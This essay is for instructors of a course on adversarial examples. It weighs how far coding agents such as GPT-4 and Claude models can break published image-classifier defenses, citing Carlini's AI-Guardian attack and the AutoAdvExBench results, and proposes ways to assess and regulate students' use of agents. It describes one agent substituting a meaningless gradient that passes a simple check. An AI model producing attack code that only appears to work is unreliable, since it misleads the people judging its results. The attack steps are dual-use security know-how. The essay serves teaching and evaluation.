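A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run programs, and revise its code after seeing the output. Whether one can do this assignment for a student depends on how routine adaptive attacks are, and specialists have given opposite answers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, one of those four researchers, called evaluating a defense "mostly a mechanistic procedure" in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023).

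### Two statements about automation

Tramèr and colleagues based their conclusion on the thirteen defenses they had just broken. The most widely useful strategy, attacking the whole defense at once, helped with only seven of them. This is a good argument against any fixed program that runs the same attacks on every model, as AutoAttack does, but a weaker one against a program that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it, which nobody had in 2020.

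Carlini meant that attackers rarely need new ideas. He wrote that breaking a published defense typically takes a few hours and that the techniques already exist. His recorded attack on the honeypot defense took two and a half hours, which he considers normal. He adds that the attacks in the 2020 study took about as long, which would come to roughly 33 hours for all thirteen. But the four researchers spent two months on them, according to Carlini's *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). Most of the work evidently happened outside those hours, presumably in choosing defenses, checking results with the defenders and writing.

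The two statements are compatible if breaking a defense is routine for people who already know which attack to use. Students don't know that yet, and the exercise mostly teaches them how to choose. The important question for a course is whether an agent can also choose the attack.

### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

In the first test, an expert did the choosing. AI-Guardian, a defense published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, uses three secrets: a mask, a pattern and a shuffled list of labels. The defense overwrites the masked pixels of each image with the pattern. The network is trained to output a specific wrong label when the pattern is present, such as "7" for an image of a 3, and the defense then translates "7" back to "3". The attacker has the network's weights and can query the defended model, but doesn't know the secrets.

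Carlini's attack recovered them one at a time. On MNIST, it worked as follows:

1. To find the mask, the attacker queries the defended model with a black image and with 784 images that each have one lit pixel. If lighting a pixel leaves the output unchanged, the defense overwrites that pixel.
2. To find the shuffled labels, the attacker runs ten PGD steps on the undefended network for every pair of digits, looking for one change that turns any 3 into a 7, any 3 into an 8, and so on. The easiest target for each digit is its secret label, because the network has already learned that switch.
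3. To find the pattern, the attacker uses gradient descent to fit one that reproduces the defended model's outputs.

Each stage recovered its secret perfectly on all 100 test models. With all three secrets, an ordinary attack on the official model at ε = 0.25 made it output the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The paper's introduction instead describes a drop in robustness from 98% to 8%, where the 8% is probably the share of images that didn't get the chosen label.

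Carlini gave GPT-4 instructions in plain English, and it wrote the attack code. He says he wrote none of the code, though he also mentions fixing simple bugs by hand when that was quicker. GPT-4 answered each prompt in less than a minute, but Carlini has no doubt that he would have finished sooner by writing the attack himself.

GPT-4 made almost no mistakes in routine code such as training loops. Its errors were in the complicated parts of the algorithms, and it kept repeating errors that Carlini had already corrected. When an instruction was unclear, it wrote code that did something else instead of asking what he meant. It also implemented his bad ideas without objection. At one point he tried to recover the pattern before the shuffled labels, which can't work, so the attack failed even though the code ran correctly.

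Carlini compares working with GPT-4 to advising four undergraduates who had never attacked a classifier, and who did the coding for the 2021 study that broke four detectors with orthogonal gradient steps. The students had to read the literature first, whereas GPT-4 already knew every common attack, but they learned from corrections. As he says, this is only one anecdote on each side, but it is useful evidence for instructors that beginners with an expert advisor can break published defenses without an agent.

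The case doesn't show that GPT-4 could have found the weakness. Carlini picked AI-Guardian partly because it was obviously insecure. One sign was that the AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the middle 90% of the picture.

### What the 2025 benchmark measured

*AutoAdvExBench* tested AI agents without an expert to guide them. Carlini and colleagues published a preprint in March 2025 and a later version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They gave agents 24 homework-style defenses from Google's self-study course and 51 implementations from research papers. The table shows the share of each group that the agents broke, meaning that their attacks cut accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy.

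| Agent | Homework-style defenses | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the preprint, and the others come from the ICML abstract by Carlini and colleagues. The preprint gives inconsistent figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code: 13%, 6 out of 51 (12%), and, in a chart caption, 9 out of 51 (18%). The ICML abstract still gives 13%, so "about one in eight" is as precise as the evidence allows.

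Asking a model to write the whole attack in one go never worked, even with eight attempts per defense. The benchmark's creators therefore built an agent that works through four steps, much as a student would:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defense's class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable.
3. Run FGSM to check that the gradient is a useful direction.
4. Extend FGSM to an iterative attack such as PGD.

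The next table shows how many of the 51 research implementations got through each step.

| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense runs | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM works | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD works | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defenses, and it never got 20 of those running in the required form. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it got more defenses running. Once a defense was running, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in 11 of 31 cases (35%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 6 of 15 (40%). The extra defenses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got running may have been harder to attack, so it may still have been better at attacking. But the gap between results on homework and on research code seems to have come largely from the difficulty of working with old,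 messy programs.

No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of the library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35.

The agent's later failures resemble a student's. On one defense, it wrapped a non-differentiable operation in code that returned the sum of the input pixels as the gradient. This gradient is nonzero, so it passes the simplest test for gradient masking, but it contains no information about the classifier. If every pixel gets the same value, FGSM only brightens or darkens the whole image. When PGD failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. With some randomized defenses, it discarded a correct program because the outputs didn't match exactly between runs.

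### Reading the benchmark's rates

Some of the 51 defenses are probably sound, so even a perfect agent wouldn't score 100%. The list includes TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of TRADES from 85% to 57% and of MART from 88% to 62%. These may be reasonable attacks on fairly robust models, but the benchmark counts both attacks as failures.

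The scores could also be inflated because several of the defenses have published breaks, which the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues consider this a minor problem because success rates stayed low and giving the agent the published attack paper didn't help much. The individual results partly support this view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced k-Winners-Take-All to 2%, but no agent broke the honeypots or the error-correcting codes, although attacks on both had been public since 2020.

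The agents were also erratic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left one homework-style defense at 92% accuracy, while an older Claude model reduced the same defense's accuracy to 0.2%. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't do a task.

All of these models are old by October 2026. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public page of run logs, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on these defenses. Current success rates are probably higher, perhaps much higher, because the rate on research code rose quickly across three Claude models, from 13% to 21% to 30%. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, though the agents rarely produced genuinely new ideas.

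Before term starts, an instructor can run a current agent on every target in the course to see how well it does. The 2025 runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At those prices, three runs on each of ten targets would have cost about $15 to $112. The accuracy the agent reaches unaided is a useful baseline for judging how much a student adds.

### Work that no longer shows understanding

GPT-4 could write ordinary attack code in 2023, so an instructor can learn little about a student's ability from a working FGSM or PGD program written at home. The same is now true of a break of a homework-style defense. An agent can also write a fluent explanation of the break and fabricate a plausible log of attempts.

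When instructors package old research code so that it runs, they save students time, but they also complete the first step for an AI agent, where half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures occurred. Agents will therefore probably break packaged research defenses more often than they did in the benchmark. Packaging is still worthwhile, because leaving old code broken would hurt honest students most.

Coding agents make a failed attack harder to interpret. If a student reports that an agent attacked a defense for three hours and accuracy stayed at 80%, the defense may be sound, or the agent may have used a meaningless gradient the whole time. Only someone who can read the attack's loss curves and gradients can tell which, so the target list should still include a defense that has held up.

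### Questions, predictions and unseen defenses

In an oral defense, staff can ask for predictions as well as explanations. They might ask what would happen to accuracy if the attack used one random draw instead of averaging over 100, or used cross-entropy instead of the logit loss. After the student answers, staff run the changed attack to check the prediction. A wrong prediction with a sensible reason deserves most of the marks, since specialists also guess wrong. At 15 minutes per student, a class of 60 takes 15 hours of staff time, more than many courses can spare.

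A written test on an unseen defense is easier to run because the whole class can take it at once, without computers. For example, students could get a page of code that rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels, crops the image at a random position, runs an ordinary network and multiplies the logits by 100. They would identify which steps stop PGD and explain how to adapt the attack to each one. The answers are to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, average the gradients over many crops, and compute the loss on the logits.

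A second version of the defense could invert the image's colors before rounding. This catches students who have only memorized "replace the preprocessing with the identity", because the identity is a poor approximation of an inversion. This small change also makes a memorized answer from a published break useless.

These tests measure whether students can recognize known problems, but not whether they can persist or form a hypothesis over several days of failed attacks. Assessing those abilities still requires the longer project, and its marks will be less reliable than they were before agents.

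### Auditing an agent's attack

Staff can also give students a finished attack to check. Each student might get four folders containing code, altered images, a log and a claimed accuracy. One attack is correct, and the others have planted faults taken from real cases:

- a custom gradient that gives every pixel the same value, as in the benchmark
- a perturbation bound that each stage measures from the previous stage's output, as in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere
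- a stand-in for a transformation that already had a usable derivative, as in the Sabre evaluation

The second fault makes the attack look too strong, and the other two make it look too weak, so students can't do well just by assuming that every claim of robustness is false. Students should name the faulty line, repair it and report the new accuracy. If they only had to label each attack sound or faulty, a student who guessed would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. Staff should also take off marks for a fault reported in the correct attack.

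The audit is closer to the work many students will do later, when a colleague or an agent hands them an attack that may be wrong. An agent can probably find some of the planted faults too, though nobody has measured how often. The audit therefore works best in a supervised lab session, at least when it is graded.

### Rules on AI use

Swarthmore's Fall 2026 seminar lets students use AI assistants as a study aid, for explanation, understanding and grammar checking. Students must note at the top of each submission which tools they used and how, and must be able to explain every line of code they hand in. They may not paste a model's output as their own writing or use AI to generate text for presentations or final project reports. The college treats undisclosed or unedited AI output as academic dishonesty, and the faculty handbook's suggested penalty for a first offense is failing the course.

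The grading supports the rule. In-lab quizzes, paper presentations and participation make up half of the grade, and each presentation includes ten minutes of questions. A student who had an agent do every lab would still have to answer questions in person.

The syllabus doesn't make clear whether an agent may write a student's adaptive attack for the final project. Its list of permitted AI uses doesn't include writing code, but the requirement to explain every line suggests that some students will submit code an AI wrote. The question is likely to come up, because the syllabus also assigns two papers on language-model agents that carry out attacks.

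A short note can also hide how much the agent did. "Used Claude for debugging" could mean one question about an error message or the entire attack. Carlini disclosed much more in his AI-Guardian paper. He printed his prompts in red and the text GPT-4 wrote in blue, and published the full transcript, including the failed ideas. For a course, the saved transcript of each agent session would be enough. Reading all of them would take too long, but staff can use them to pick questions for the oral defense.

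### Whether to allow agents

The case for allowing agents is strongest for the work that teaches students least, such as getting a 2019 repository to run on a current machine. That mostly means sorting out library versions, and students can spend the time saved forming and testing hypotheses. They will also use agents in later jobs and should learn how these tools fail. A ban on agents for work done at home is nearly impossible to enforce, and it puts students who obey it at a disadvantage.

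Carlini found that using GPT-4 well required knowledge of the field, which let him fix its bugs quickly and recognize when a failure was due to his own idea. Beginners get that knowledge partly by writing bad attacks and finding out what is wrong with them. If an agent repairs a bug before the student has seen its effect, the student may never learn what a failing attack looks like. No study has measured this loss for attacks on classifiers or shown that students who use agents learn the same amount.

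Another objection is that students who can pay for a stronger model or more runs will reduce a defense's accuracy further and so score higher on the automatically graded part. The course can give everyone the same agent and spending limit. At the highest price in the 2025 benchmark, $20 per student would have paid for five full attempts on one defense.

A reasonable compromise is to change the rule on agents from stage to stage. Students write FGSM and PGD themselves, then write PGD again, in about thirty lines, from an empty file in a supervised session. Once they can do that, they may use the course's agent to reproduce a defense and build the adaptive attack, provided they hand in the transcripts. The grade for the adaptive attack should rest mainly on the oral defense, the unseen defense and the audit, with a smaller share for the model's accuracy on the submitted images. Students who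 bring a strong attack but can't explain it would still get some credit, because the altered images are valid evidence about the defense regardless of who wrote the code.
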